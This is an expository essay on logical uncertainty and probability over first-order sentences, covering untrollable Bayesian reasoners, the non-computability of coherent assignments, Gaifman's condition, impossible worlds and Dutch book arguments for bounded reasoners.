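*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) presents Sam Eisenstat's construction of a Bayesian reasoner whose credences a troll cannot push arbitrarily far. The construction starts from a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. The reasoner treats the theorems it will see as successive draws from μ, discarding any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic alone. Its credence in a sentence x is the probability that x appears somewhere in the sequence.

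When the reasoner sees its n-th theorem t, it conditions on "t was the n-th sentence drawn" instead of "t is true". Under the earlier approach, learning "x → t" lowered the credence in x because the reasoner doubted t. Now the next sentence drawn is x with probability at least μ(x), no matter how many unlikely consequences of x the troll has revealed. Likewise, it is ¬x with probability at least μ(¬x). The credence in x therefore stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(¬x) until the sentences seen so far prove or refute x by propositional logic.

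The credences also converge, even for sentences that are never settled. Suppose x is drawn with probability 0.01, and take a finite set of sentences that includes x and ¬x and leaves out sentences with a total probability of 0.0001. The draws then reach x or ¬x before any sentence outside the set at least 99% of the time, so facts about the outside sentences can hardly affect the credence in x. The sentences inside the set have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some point the reasoner has ruled out every combination it ever will. From then on the credence in x barely moves, and choosing a larger set makes the remaining movement as small as desired.

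The argument also shows that the limit depends only on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. If the reasoner sees every logical truth, the limit is fully coherent, even though the reasoner checks only propositional consistency at each finite stage. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) extends the construction to constraints that a program can check, with propositional consistency as one example.

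The protection is weak for most sentences. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), Demski's hand-drawn version, pointed out that the chances in μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a chance above 0.01. For any other sentence, the guaranteed lower limit is 0.01 or less, and a troll may be able to swing its credence across most of the range from 0 to 1 for a long time before it settles. Another reader noted that the reasoner never learns that someone is selecting the theorems. Even after a thousand theorems that count against x, it still expects the next one to be an ordinary draw from μ. Logical induction also resists trolls, but its credences are not exactly those of a Bayesian.

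## What no computable assignment can do

Local redistribution makes the weights on a reasonable Hintikka tree converge to 0 for every inconsistent constituent and to a positive value for every consistent one. No algorithm can compute these limits, or any other assignment with these two properties.

A weight can be any real number between 0 and 1, so computing it means approximating it. An assignment is *computable* if some algorithm takes a constituent δ and a whole number n and returns a fraction within 2^−n of the weight of δ.

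Suppose there were such an algorithm for weights with both properties. To find out whether δ is consistent, we could run two searches side by side:

1. Approximate the weight of δ more and more closely. Stop if some approximation is greater than its own margin of error, 2^−n. The weight is then above 0, so δ is consistent.
2. Expand δ one level at a time and test its refinements. Stop if they all fail at some depth. Then δ is inconsistent.

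If δ is consistent, it has some positive weight w, and the first search stops by the time 2^−n is less than w/2. If δ is inconsistent, the second search stops, by completeness. One of the two always stops, so we could decide whether any given constituent is consistent, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

The argument also works directly for sentences. A sentence is not valid exactly when its negation has positive credence, so the first search would eventually find every sentence that is not valid. A search for proofs finds every valid sentence, so the two searches together would decide validity.

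The first search uses only lower bounds. It would also work with an algorithm that produced better and better lower bounds on each weight without error estimates, so no such algorithm exists either. The same is true of upper bounds, because the weights at each depth add up to 1, so upper bounds on the weights of all the other constituents of that depth would give a lower bound on δ's weight.

### Either property alone is easy

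Each of the two properties is available to a computable assignment that gives up the other.

Equal division from the top gives every constituent positive weight, including the inconsistent ones. At the other extreme, an assignment can put all its weight on what is true of the rational numbers in their usual order. Exactly one constituent of each depth is true of them, and we can find it by expanding constituents together with the axioms for such an order. Giving that constituent weight 1 and all others of the same depth weight 0 produces a Hintikka tree that an algorithm can compute exactly. This assignment gives credence 1 to every valid sentence and 0 to every inconsistent one, but it also gives every other sentence credence 1 or 0, depending on whether the sentence is true of the rationals. For example, it gives credence 1 to the sentence that nothing is less than itself, which is not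 a logical truth.

A computable assignment can give positive weight to far more of the consistent possibilities than this. One such assignment lists all the finite interpretations of the vocabulary, gives the i-th one weight 1/2^i, and gives each constituent the total weight of the interpretations in which it is true. A machine can check truth in a finite domain, so adding up the first n terms gives a constituent's weight to within 2^−n. Every inconsistent constituent has weight 0, and every constituent with a finite model has positive weight. The assignment wrongly excludes only the possibilities that require infinitely many individuals, such as a transitive order in which nothing is less than itself and everything has something below it.

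| Assignment | Computable | Inconsistent constituents get 0 | Consistent constituents get a positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division from the top | yes | no | yes |
| Truth in the rationals | yes | yes | one at each depth |
| Mixture of finite interpretations | yes | yes | those with a finite model |
| Limit of local redistribution | no | yes | yes |

We could add the rationals to the mixture, along with other infinite interpretations whose truths an algorithm can decide, but we can't add arithmetic. Let T again be the conjunction of the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, and suppose that a computable assignment gave credence 0 to every inconsistent constituent and a positive credence c to T. If T proves φ, then "T and φ" is equivalent to T and has credence c. If T refutes φ, then "T and φ" has credence 0. Approximating these credences to within c/4 would therefore separate the sentences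 T proves from those it refutes, and no algorithm can do that. So a computable reasoner that gives no credence to any contradiction must be certain that the axioms of arithmetic are false.

These examples also show that two statements in Huang's paper need correcting. He defines a *depth Hintikka tree* as one in which every inconsistent constituent has weight 0, and says that such a tree is not computable because inconsistency is undecidable. The tree for the rationals fits this definition but is computable. Huang's proof assumes that consistent constituents have positive weight, and it is correct once the definition includes this condition. The limit of local redistribution satisfies the condition, so his convergence result still holds.

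A depth Hintikka tree gives credence 0 only to inconsistent sentences, because only their normal forms consist entirely of inconsistent constituents. The other statement is that this holds for every sentence that is not valid, but ∃x Px is a counterexample. Its normal form is "Mixed or All P", and with equal weights at depth 1 its credence is 1/2. If both properties hold, valid sentences have credence 1, inconsistent ones have 0, and all others fall strictly in between.

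### How far present credences are from their limits

A reasoner that starts from a computable, reasonable tree and expands it level by level needs only a finite calculation at each level, and its credences converge. Logicians call a quantity *limit-computable* if an algorithm can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to it. The algorithm need not indicate when a guess is close.

No algorithm can calculate the level from which these credences stay within a given distance of their limits. Take a surviving constituent whose current weight is w. If it is consistent, its weight never falls, so its limit is at least w. If it is inconsistent, its limit is 0. Suppose an algorithm could calculate a level from which the weight stays within w/3 of its limit. The reasoner could expand to that level and check the weight. A weight of 0 would mean that the constituent had been refuted. Any other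 weight would be at least w, so the limit would be at least 2w/3 and the constituent would be consistent. The reasoner could then decide whether any constituent is consistent, which no algorithm can do.

Earlier we saw a sentence that is consistent exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. A reasoner's credence in that sentence converges to 0 if the conjecture is false and to a positive value if it is true. Anyone who could compute the gap between the current credence and its limit to any desired accuracy could settle the conjecture.

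Even approximating the limiting credence of every sentence is impossible if the allowed error is small enough. T is consistent, so its limiting credence is some positive number c. By the argument about T above, no algorithm can give the limiting credence of every sentence to within c/4. If c were 0.04, for example, no algorithm could give them all to within 0.01.

### Certainty about arithmetic

The philosopher Hilary Putnam set two requirements for a theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally to a computing machine. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that the two requirements conflict once the language includes arithmetic, because no computable assignment can both be coherent and give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic.

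Their proof extracts a theory from the probabilities. Suppose P were such an assignment, and go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order:

1. For the first sentence φ, P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1, so at least one of the two is positive. Approximate both until one of them turns out to be above 0, and accept that one.
2. Let A be the conjunction of everything accepted so far, with P(A) > 0. For the next sentence φ, P(A ∧ φ) + P(A ∧ ¬φ) = P(A), so again at least one of the two is positive. Approximate both until one turns out to be above 0, and accept φ or ¬φ accordingly.
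3. Continue in this way forever.

Peano arithmetic never refutes the conjunction of the accepted sentences, because that conjunction has positive probability at every stage and anything Peano arithmetic refutes has probability 0. For every sentence, the procedure accepts either the sentence or its negation. The accepted sentences therefore form a computable theory that is complete and consistent and contains Peano arithmetic. No such theory exists, by Barkley Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

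Unlike the proof for pure logic, this proof does not require P to be positive on every consistent sentence. Pure logic needs that requirement because an assignment could otherwise put all its weight on a computable complete theory, such as the theory of the rationals as an ordered set, but Peano arithmetic has no consistent extension of that kind. Even rough approximations are impossible here too. Theorems have probability 1 and refutable sentences have probability 0, so computing every probability to within 1/3 would separate them, which no algorithm can do.

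Mercier and colleagues also show that limit-computable assignments for Peano arithmetic exist. One construction starts by accepting the theorems, then goes through the sentences in order, accepting each one that is consistent with those already accepted and the negation of each one that is not. No algorithm can decide whether there is a contradiction, but a machine can proceed as if there is none, keep searching, and revise its choices when it finds one. It revises each choice only finitely often, so the choices converge to a complete theory. Assigning probability 1 to the sentences in that theory and 0 to all others is coherent, but it rules out learning.

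Observations can change the credences in a mixture of several such theories. Suppose E is a predicate for some observable property, and the mixture gives weight 0.3 to a theory that starts from "the fifth individual is E" and weight 0.7 to one that starts from "the fifth individual is not E". Observing that the fifth individual is E then moves all the credence to the first theory.

Mercier and colleagues are not satisfied with this. Statisticians also rely on methods that are guaranteed to work only in the limit, but they usually know something about how fast the methods converge. A limit-computable probability comes with no guarantee about its speed of convergence, and Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". This seems slightly too harsh for local redistribution. Its user knows at every level that the limit for a surviving constituent is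 either 0 or at least the current weight, so the uncertainty is about whether the constituent is consistent and how much weight it may still gain.

Other work starts from this impossibility and develops a theory of approximation. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) studies algorithms that produce a sequence of probabilities for each sentence, with a coherent assignment as the limit. One way to enforce more of coherence at each step is to require the n-th assignment to give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less, an idea the paper traces to Demski. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that the market prices it defines also converge to a coherent assignment. If the market trades in the sentences of Peano arithmetic, each day's prices are computable, but the limiting assignment cannot be.

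### Gaifman's condition

Coherent assignments are plentiful if nobody has to compute them, because by Gaifman's theorem of 1964 every probability distribution over the models of a theory yields one. In the same year he introduced a further condition, for languages that have names for individuals. With the numerals 0, 1, 2, … as names, it is

P(∃x ψ(x)) = the limit of P(ψ(0) ∨ ψ(1) ∨ … ∨ ψ(n)) as n increases.

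The probability that something is ψ must come entirely from the named instances. This requirement is natural for someone who observes a sequence of swans and takes "all swans are white" to mean that the first is white, the second is white, and so on. Mercier and colleagues show that it follows if every interpretation has exactly the named individuals as its domain.

The condition is extremely strong in arithmetic. Let ψ(n) mean that n is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If a counterexample exists, Peano arithmetic proves it by calculation, so ∃x ψ(x) has probability 1. If none exists, Peano arithmetic refutes every instance ψ(n), so each finite disjunction of instances has probability 0 and, by the condition, so does ∃x ψ(x). The prior probability of Goldbach's conjecture is therefore 1 if the conjecture is true and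 0 if it is false.

Repeating this argument for sentences with more alternations of "for every" and "there is" shows that every sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1 if it is true of the natural numbers and 0 otherwise. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetic sentences. A formula of arithmetic can define any limit-computable assignment, so no assignment that satisfies Gaifman's condition is even limit-computable.

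Gaifman and Marc Snir, who developed the framework in 1982, knew of this problem. They proposed judging a prior only by its values on quantifier-free empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", because those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of adding arithmetic to the language. A reasoner could compute its credences about the data but not its credences in hypotheses that need quantifiers.

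### Learning universal statements

Gaifman's condition is attractive because of what it does for learning. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of "everything is ψ" after the instances from 0 to n have all held is

P(∀x ψ(x)) / P(ψ(0) ∧ … ∧ ψ(n)).

Under the condition, the denominator falls towards the numerator, so if the prior is positive, the ratio rises to 1. With a prior of 0.1, the ratio is 0.2 when the denominator has fallen to 0.5 and about 0.91 when it has fallen to 0.11. Without the condition, the denominator could level off at 0.2 because the reasoner gives credence 0.1 to worlds in which every named individual is ψ and some unnamed one is not. The ratio would then never rise above one half.

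The prior has to be positive for this to work. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, trace this requirement to a principle of the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, that an event singled out in advance with probability 0 will not happen. They work in higher-order logic, which can also quantify over properties and functions, and distinguish two versions:

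- *Strong Cournot:* every satisfiable sentence has positive probability.
- *Cournot:* every sentence that is true in some *separating* interpretation has positive probability. Roughly, an interpretation is separating if the things that the language can name are enough to tell any two different functions apart.

Some probability assignment provably satisfies both Gaifman's condition and the weaker Cournot condition, and any such assignment learns in the limit. To construct one, we can put a distribution on interpretations and transfer it to sentences. For instance, we can choose a separating interpretation for each sentence that has one, and give the i-th choice a weight proportional to 1/2^i. This shows that the assignment exists, but no algorithm can make these choices in general.

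Strong Cournot is incompatible with Gaifman's condition. By Gödel's theorem, there is a statement ∀x ψ(x) that is true of the natural numbers but that T cannot prove, where ψ is a property that T can check by calculation for each number. The sentence "T, and something is not ψ" is therefore satisfiable, so strong Cournot requires it to have positive probability. But T proves ψ(n) for each number n, so Gaifman's condition requires its probability to be 0.

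The limit of local redistribution satisfies strong Cournot for first-order sentences, because every consistent constituent has positive weight. So if Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is true but T does not prove it, the credence that a reasoner using this limit has in the conjecture given T stays below some fixed number less than 1, however many even numbers the reasoner checks.

A condition weaker than Gaifman's could require only that a reasoner's computable credences converge, and that they converge to 1 for every true Π1 statement. A Π1 statement has the form "every number passes this check", where the check is a calculation that always ends. Goldbach's conjecture is an example. A Π2 statement has the form "for every number n there is a number m such that the pair passes this check". An example is the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

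Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in July 2013, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the modest requirement has a drawback. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), an assignment that becomes certain of true Π1 statements in the limit, and has some plausible coherence properties, must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 statements.

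This can happen with a self-referential sentence of the kind Gödel constructed, such as a sentence φ that is equivalent to "from some stage on, the credence in φ stays below 0.99".

- Suppose φ is true. Then for some N, the Π1 statement "at every stage from N on, the credence in φ is below 0.99" is true, so its limiting credence is 1. It implies φ, so φ also has limiting credence 1. But the credence in φ stays below 0.99, which is a contradiction.
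- So φ is false, and its credence reaches 0.99 again and again. Since the credence converges, its limit is at least 0.99. The negation of φ is a true Π2 statement, and its limiting credence is at most 0.01.

Replacing 0.99 with a number closer to 1 makes the limiting credence of the true statement as low as we like.

If the limits are fully coherent and give probability 1 to Peano arithmetic, even the requirement about Π1 statements is impossible to meet. Let a be the first stage from which the credence in a sentence χ always stays below 2/3, and b the first stage from which it always stays above 1/3. At least one of these stages exists because the credence converges. Let χ be equivalent to "a exists, and b does not come before it". If χ is true, it follows from one true Π1 statement (that the credence stays below 2/3 from a on) and finitely many calculations, so its limiting credence is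 1, even though its credence stays below 2/3 from a on. If χ is false, then b exists, and a either comes after b or does not exist. The negation of χ follows in the same way, so the limiting credence of χ is 0, even though its credence stays above 1/3 from b on.

Only reasoners whose limiting credences meet some coherence conditions and violate others can therefore make the trade that Sawin and Demski describe. Logical induction over Peano arithmetic has fully coherent limiting credences, so its credences in some true Π1 statements do not converge to 1.

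## What a credence in something impossible means

Consider again the constituent C, whose only kind of individual is not less than itself and has something above it but nothing below it. C passes the mechanical test at depth 2, but all its refinements fail at depth 3. Suppose a reasoner working at depth 2 gives C a credence of 0.2. It is unclear what this is a credence in, because C cannot be true: anything above an individual has that individual below it. A credence of 0.2 in rain tomorrow, by contrast, is a credence in a way the weather could turn out.

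### Worlds whose contents change

From 1962, Hintikka advocated a possible-worlds analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows a sentence if it is true in every world that their knowledge leaves open. Critics objected that this makes everyone logically omniscient, since a logical truth holds in every possible world. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, Hintikka (1989) agrees that people are not logically omniscient and answers the objection by including some impossible worlds among those that a person's knowledge can leave open. The paper first appeared in 1975 as a companion to Veikko Rantala's *Urn models* (1975), which showed how to construct such worlds.

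Philosophers have defined impossible worlds in several ways, including as "ways things could not have been" and as worlds where the laws of logic fail (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Impossible Worlds*). Rantala's more specific construction treats each quantifier as a draw from an urn of individuals, and the urn's contents may depend on earlier draws. French's *A Sequent Calculus for Urn Logic* (2015) describes an urn model as a set of individuals, a fixed specification of which predicates hold of them, and a rule that gives the urn's contents after each sequence of draws. If the contents never change, the model is an ordinary interpretation.

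C is true in the following urn model:

- There are two individuals, a and b. The only instance of < is a < b.
- At first, the urn contains only a.
- After someone draws a, the urn contains both a and b.

The first draw must produce a, which is not less than itself. The second produces either a again, which is unrelated to a, or b, which is above a, but never anything below a. So the only kind of individual available on the first draw is the kind that C lists, and C is true. In this urn, "something has something above it" is true and "something has something below it" is false, although the two sentences are logically equivalent.

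Suppose the urn still contains a and b after someone has drawn a and then b. Drawing a again on the third draw shows that b has something below it. If b had been in the urn from the start, it could have been drawn first, but C rules out a first draw of any individual with something below it. This is the contradiction that appeared when we expanded C to depth 3. A refutation therefore shows that the constituent could be true only in a world whose contents change.

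### How much the urn may change

Without further restrictions, urn models make too much possible. French gives an example with two individuals, a and b, where only a has the property F. Both are in the urn at first, but whichever one is drawn first is missing on the second draw. The sentence "for every y, if everything is F, then y is F" is valid, but it is false in this urn. If y is b, only a is left for the second draw, so "everything is F" is true although b is not F.

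The constituent that describes French's urn fails the reappearance condition immediately, because the individual that is F has no companion that is F. Every constituent in a language without equality has an urn model, even if it is blatantly contradictory. We can build one by putting a separate individual in the urn for each node of the constituent's internal tree and, after each draw, leaving only the children of the node just drawn. Each description concerns only individuals on a single path, so no two descriptions conflict.

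French notes that the logicians Cresswell and Olin used a different rule, under which the urn's contents depend only on the individuals the formula in question mentions. "Everything is F" does not mention y, so French's sentence remains valid under their rule. But C is still true in its urn, because its inner quantifiers concern what is above or below x.

The two conditions of the mechanical test limit how much the urn may change. Reappearance requires that each individual drawn, or one that looks just like it, be available again. Agreement requires that the urn look the same before and after a draw, at the level of detail that the constituent's remaining depth allows. C's urn meets both conditions at depth 2 because, before and after the first draw, it contains only individuals that are not less than themselves.

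According to French, Hintikka had a similar restriction in mind. He allowed "almost-invariant" worlds, whose contents stay constant until a person has made n draws, where n depends on that person's cognitive capacities. Only the invariant worlds determine what is logically true, so C remains a contradiction even though a person may be unable to rule it out.

The number n cannot simply be the reasoner's depth. If the first two draws come from the same contents, no sentence of depth 2 can distinguish the urn from an ordinary interpretation, and C is false. Allowing a change just before the last draw is enough to make C true, but not every sentence with a hidden inconsistency. Some inconsistent constituents of depth d must have refinements at depth d+1 that pass the test, since otherwise d+1 would be a computable bound on the depth needed to expose an inconsistency. An urn model of such a refinement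 must already change within the first d draws. The agreement condition therefore tests whether the reasoner can notice a change at its working depth, which is what matters.

Urn models also let us interpret the credence in a sentence as the chance that it is true in a randomly drawn urn, just as a coherent credence is the chance that a sentence is true in a randomly drawn ordinary model. Exactly one constituent of each depth is true in each urn. Converting a sentence into normal form doesn't change its truth value in an urn, because the conversion uses only propositional logic and the rule that "there is" distributes over "or", which also hold in urns. So for each constituent of the working depth, we can choose an urn in which it is true and draw that urn with probability equal to the constituent's weight.

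But the reasoner need not believe that the world may be such an urn. Someone who wonders whether everything has something above it is asking about a fixed domain, and would reject the idea that new individuals appear while they are thinking. If "C is true" meant "the world is an urn like this one", the credence of 0.2 would be in a different, consistent claim. We can use the urn to explain why C looks acceptable at depth 2 and which mistakes go together with accepting it, but not to explain what the reasoner thinks it is uncertain about.

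### Possibility relative to a person

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that, for the purposes of credence, a sentence is possible for a person unless they know that it is false. The laws of probability then need only a small change. A logical truth must have credence 1 if the person knows that it is true. If the person knows that two sentences are incompatible, their credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their credences in each.

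On this view, C is possible for the reasoner at depth 2 but not at depth 3, although the world and the logical facts stay the same. The credence of 0.2 is C's share of the reasoner's confidence, which is divided among the candidates it has not yet eliminated. This reading doesn't require a situation in which C is true, and it fits what the reasoner would report about itself better than the urn does.

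Credences from a revised Hintikka tree obey Hacking's weaker laws if we say that a reasoner knows what its expansion has established so far. A sentence has credence 1 if its normal form contains every surviving constituent. If two sentences share no surviving constituent, the credence in their disjunction is the sum of their credences.

However, people do not work things out in order of depth. A person who compares "above" with "below" gives C credence 0 without expanding anything, and the same person may be unsure of a long tautology to which the tree gives credence 1. Hacking's laws allow for both, but they also permit any credence in C between 0 and 1 before the refutation and do not determine where that credence should go afterwards.

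### The betting argument

The standard objection to any positive credence in C is the Dutch book argument, which here has five premises:

1. A reasoner with credence c in a sentence regards c dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and will buy or sell at that price.
2. This reasoner has credence 0.2 in C, so it will pay 20 cents for a ticket on C.
3. C is false in every interpretation, so the ticket never pays.
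4. The reasoner therefore loses 20 cents whatever the world is like.
5. It is irrational to accept prices that guarantee a loss whatever the world is like.

If all five are true, the only rational credence in C is 0.

Hacking's idea suggests a reply to the fifth premise. A loss is guaranteed relative to a range of possibilities, and the reasoner has not ruled out C, in which the ticket pays. The bookmaker can be sure of a profit only because it has expanded C to depth 3. A bookmaker who has seen a coin land tails can also be sure of a profit from selling a ticket on heads for 50 cents, but the buyer is not irrational for lacking that information. Daniel Garber elaborated this reply in 1983. Robbie Williams later applied the same idea to another defence of the probability axioms, based on the accuracy of credences instead of bets.

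We can make the reply precise for a Hintikka tree. Suppose the bookmaker has refuted only constituents that the reasoner has also refuted. The reasoner's prices are expected payoffs, calculated from its weights on the surviving constituents, so any combination of bets at those prices has an expected gain of zero. A combination that lost the reasoner money in every surviving constituent would have a negative expected gain, so there is no such combination. A bookmaker with no more logical knowledge than the reasoner therefore cannot guarantee a profit.

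A defender of the original argument can say that the coin is a poor comparison, because nobody can work out how a coin landed just by thinking, while the reasoner already has everything it needs to refute C. On this view, the reasoner's ignorance is a defect in its reasoning, even if an excusable one. This is plausible for C, which fails one level deeper. It is less plausible as a general requirement, because no computable assignment can rule out every inconsistent constituent while keeping every consistent one open. The argument describes an ideal that reasoners can approach, but falling short of it does not by itself make 0.2 a mistake for a reasoner that has reached only depth 2.

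### How much a better logician can win

The reply shows that the reasoner need not be irrational, but the reasoner still loses the 20 cents. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane measure degrees of incoherence by the largest loss that a bookmaker can guarantee, relative to the size of the bets. We can calculate this for a Hintikka tree by taking the size of the bets to be the total face value of the tickets.

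Let w be the total weight of the hidden inconsistencies at the reasoner's working depth. A bookmaker who can identify them all sells the reasoner, for w dollars, a ticket that pays one dollar if their disjunction is true. The ticket never pays, so the bookmaker gains w dollars.

No other set of bets with a total face value of one dollar guarantees more. Suppose the reasoner loses at least L in every consistent constituent. Its result can differ by at most one dollar between any two constituents, so in the inconsistent ones it gains at most 1 − L. Its expected gain is zero, so

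0 ≤ w(1 − L) − (1 − w)L = w − L,

and L is at most w. The reasoner's degree of incoherence is exactly the weight it gives to hidden inconsistencies. If C is the only one, this is 0.2.

Under local redistribution, the weight of a consistent constituent never falls, so the guaranteed loss on bets about sentences up to a given depth never rises as the reasoner expands further, and it eventually reaches 0. Under global conditioning, the guaranteed loss can rise. Suppose that B is inconsistent and A is consistent in the earlier example, where refuting refinements of A raised B from 1/2 to 4/5. The price of a losing ticket on B then rises from 50 to 80 cents because the reasoner has learned more logic.

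The result depends on how we measure the size of the bets. If we measure the loss against the amount the reasoner risks, a ticket on C loses 100% of its price whether that price is 20 cents or a millionth of a cent. All positive credences in a hidden inconsistency then count as equally bad. Measuring the loss against the ticket's face value is more useful for comparing reasoners that aren't omniscient.

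If all its unrefuted possibilities have positive weight, the reasoner has no general way to calculate its own w, for the same reason that no algorithm can count the inconsistent constituents of every depth. But it can sometimes protect itself by rejecting the first premise. If a bookmaker who may have expanded further is eager to sell tickets on C, the offer is evidence against C, just as it would be if the bookmaker had inside information about a horse.

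### Propositions that no sentence expresses

*Impossible worlds and partial belief* (Elliott, 2017) raises a different objection, about the objects of credence. The usual probabilistic model treats a proposition as a set of worlds and a sentence as expressing the set of worlds where it is true. It assigns a credence to each proposition in a family that contains the complement of each of its members and the intersection of any two. Elliott asks what happens if we add impossible worlds freely, so that for any set of sentences there is a world where exactly those sentences are true.

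The model can then reproduce any credences. To give three arbitrary sentences credences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, we put weight 0.2 on a world where only these three are true, 0.3 on one where only the first two are true, 0.4 on one where only the first is true, and 0.1 on one where no sentence is true. This works even if the second sentence is the double negation of the first. Elliott objects that if we keep only the propositions that sentences express, the weights on worlds are just a complicated way of listing someone's credences.

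If we keep complements and intersections instead, most of the objects of credence become obscure. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in "roses are red". They then have credence 0.3 in the set of worlds where this sentence is not true. No sentence expresses that set. Even "roses are not red" doesn't, because in some worlds both sentences are true and in others neither is. The model therefore contains at least as many inexpressible propositions as expressible ones. Elliott accepts that a few thoughts may be impossible to put into words, but finds it implausible that such thoughts accompany every ordinary belief.

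This objection does not apply to constituents. At a given depth, each set of constituents is the normal form of a sentence, so sentences can also express the complements and intersections of these sets. The objection would apply if we treated individual urns as the basic possibilities and gave a credence to every set of them, because many urns satisfy the same constituent and no sentence of that depth distinguishes between them.

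Some sets of infinite paths through the refinement tree also can't be expressed by any sentence, such as the set of all paths that are never refuted. But the reasoner needs credences only in sentences, and the sets that sentences express are closed under complement and finite intersection. Elliott's argument relies only on these operations.

Elliott anticipated this way of avoiding the problem and described its drawback. To avoid inexpressible propositions, we need a sentence for each sentence that is true in exactly the worlds where the original is not true, and a sentence for each pair that is true in exactly the worlds where both are true. Elliott assumes that for any three jointly consistent sentences, there is a world where all three are true and none of their direct denials is true. The required sentences must then be logically equivalent to the negation and the conjunction. If they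 are the negation and conjunction themselves, as is most natural, every world obeys all of the propositional logic that "not" and "and" can express. The model then describes an agent who never makes a mistake about a huge range of inferences, some of them very complex.

The depth-bounded reasoner has this drawback in full, since it gives credence 1 to every truth-table tautology. Elliott doubts that letting such an agent fail at other simple inferences helps much. It helps considerably in a theory of logical uncertainty for first-order logic, because the undecidable questions all concern quantifiers. But the model is unrealistic as a description of human beings, in just the way Elliott says.

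### Between "anything goes" and omniscience

Bjerring (2010), in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces*, presents a related dilemma. If "anything goes" in impossible worlds, they can represent agents who cannot make the simplest inference. But ordinary reasoners make simple inferences, so to model them we need worlds that contain subtle contradictions but no blatant ones. Bjerring argues that such a collection of worlds is hard, if not impossible, to find.

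He proved a precise version for propositional logic in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*. No collection of worlds satisfies all three of these conditions:

1. Some of the worlds are impossible.
2. None of them is partial, meaning that for every sentence, each world makes either the sentence or its negation true.
3. None of them is blatantly impossible.

A contradiction is blatant, roughly, if an agent can expose it with a single step of reasoning.

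The basic difficulty is that any impossible world that is not partial is blatantly impossible. If a world is impossible, some chain of simple steps leads from sentences true in it to an explicit contradiction. If every sentence in the chain is true in that world, so is the contradiction. Otherwise, some sentence in the chain is the first that is not true there, and its negation is true because the world is not partial. But that sentence follows in one step from others that are true in the world, so the world is again blatantly impossible.

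Constituents avoid the dilemma because they are partial. C settles every sentence of depth 2 or less but leaves many deeper ones open, making neither them nor their negations true. The reasoning that refutes C goes through sentences of depth 3 that C leaves open. A consistent constituent is partial in the same way, so the reasoner cannot use partiality to tell whether a constituent is consistent.

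An infinite path through the refinement tree settles every sentence, so it is not partial. By completeness, each path that contains an inconsistent constituent eventually reaches one that fails the mechanical test. If we call failing that test "blatant", Bjerring's conclusion holds here for first-order logic as well. Every impossible complete path is blatantly impossible, and a contradiction can be subtle only relative to a finite depth. The reasoner at depth 2 can leave C open only because it has not yet examined the rest of any path below C.

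This puts the depth-bounded reasoner between Bjerring's two extremes, but it still doesn't match ordinary people, whom Bjerring and Skipper describe in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* as logically competent but not omniscient. The reasoner at depth 2 recognises every tautology. But because it assigns 0.2 to C, its credence that "something has something above it" implies "something has something below it" is at most 0.8, even though a student in a first logic course can prove the implication in a few lines.

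## How far to expand and what it costs

The reasoner at depth 2 would refute C by expanding it one more level, but it cannot know this before doing the expansion. If C were consistent, no amount of expansion would refute it. Expanding another level can also move a credence in the wrong direction. Suppose D is consistent and has weight 0.6, while E has weight 0.4 and two inconsistent refinements, E1 and E2, with weight 0.2 each. The sentence "D or E1" is valid because E2 is never true, and it starts with credence 0.8. If E1 is refuted first, local redistribution gives its weight to E2, and the credence in "D or E1" drops to 0.6. It rises to 1 only when E2 is refuted too. Huang notes that the credence in a valid sentence need not rise steadily, and that no algorithm can compute how many times it will change.

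### The price of thinking

Savage's complaint about the remote digit of pi was partly that computing it could cost more than the bet is worth. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

Suppose correctly naming the digit's parity wins one dollar. A guess wins half the time, so computing the digit raises the expected winnings by 50 cents and isn't worth five dollars of computer time. A reasoner can make this calculation only if its credence can be one half. If its credence were already 0 or 1, as coherence requires, the computation would seem to have no value.

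Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restate Savage's challenge as the question of how to represent uncertainty so that one can "learn from mere thinking and/or computing". They list two existing replies. One drops the rule that anyone with credences in some propositions must also have credences in all their logical combinations. The other is a device from the statistician I. J. Good, which they connect with a failure to use all the available evidence. They themselves propose using degrees of incoherence, the measure of guaranteed loss described earlier, as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

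Good also coined the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through thinking, without any new observation. In chess, one of his examples, the position already determines how the game would end with perfect play, but a program's estimate of its chances changes as it looks further ahead. The weights on a Hintikka tree are dynamic probabilities in this sense. Good used the name "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility when the time and effort spent thinking count against it.

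Suppose someone offers $100 for a correct answer to whether a certain constituent is consistent, and the reasoner is 80% confident that it is. If the reasoner answers now, it expects to win $80. Suppose it also thinks there is a 5% chance that expanding to the next level will expose an inconsistency. It would then change its answer and win $100 instead of nothing, so expanding to the next level is worth 0.05 × $100 = $5. Expanding through all further levels is worth at most $20, because the reasoner thinks there is only a 20% chance that the constituent is inconsistent.

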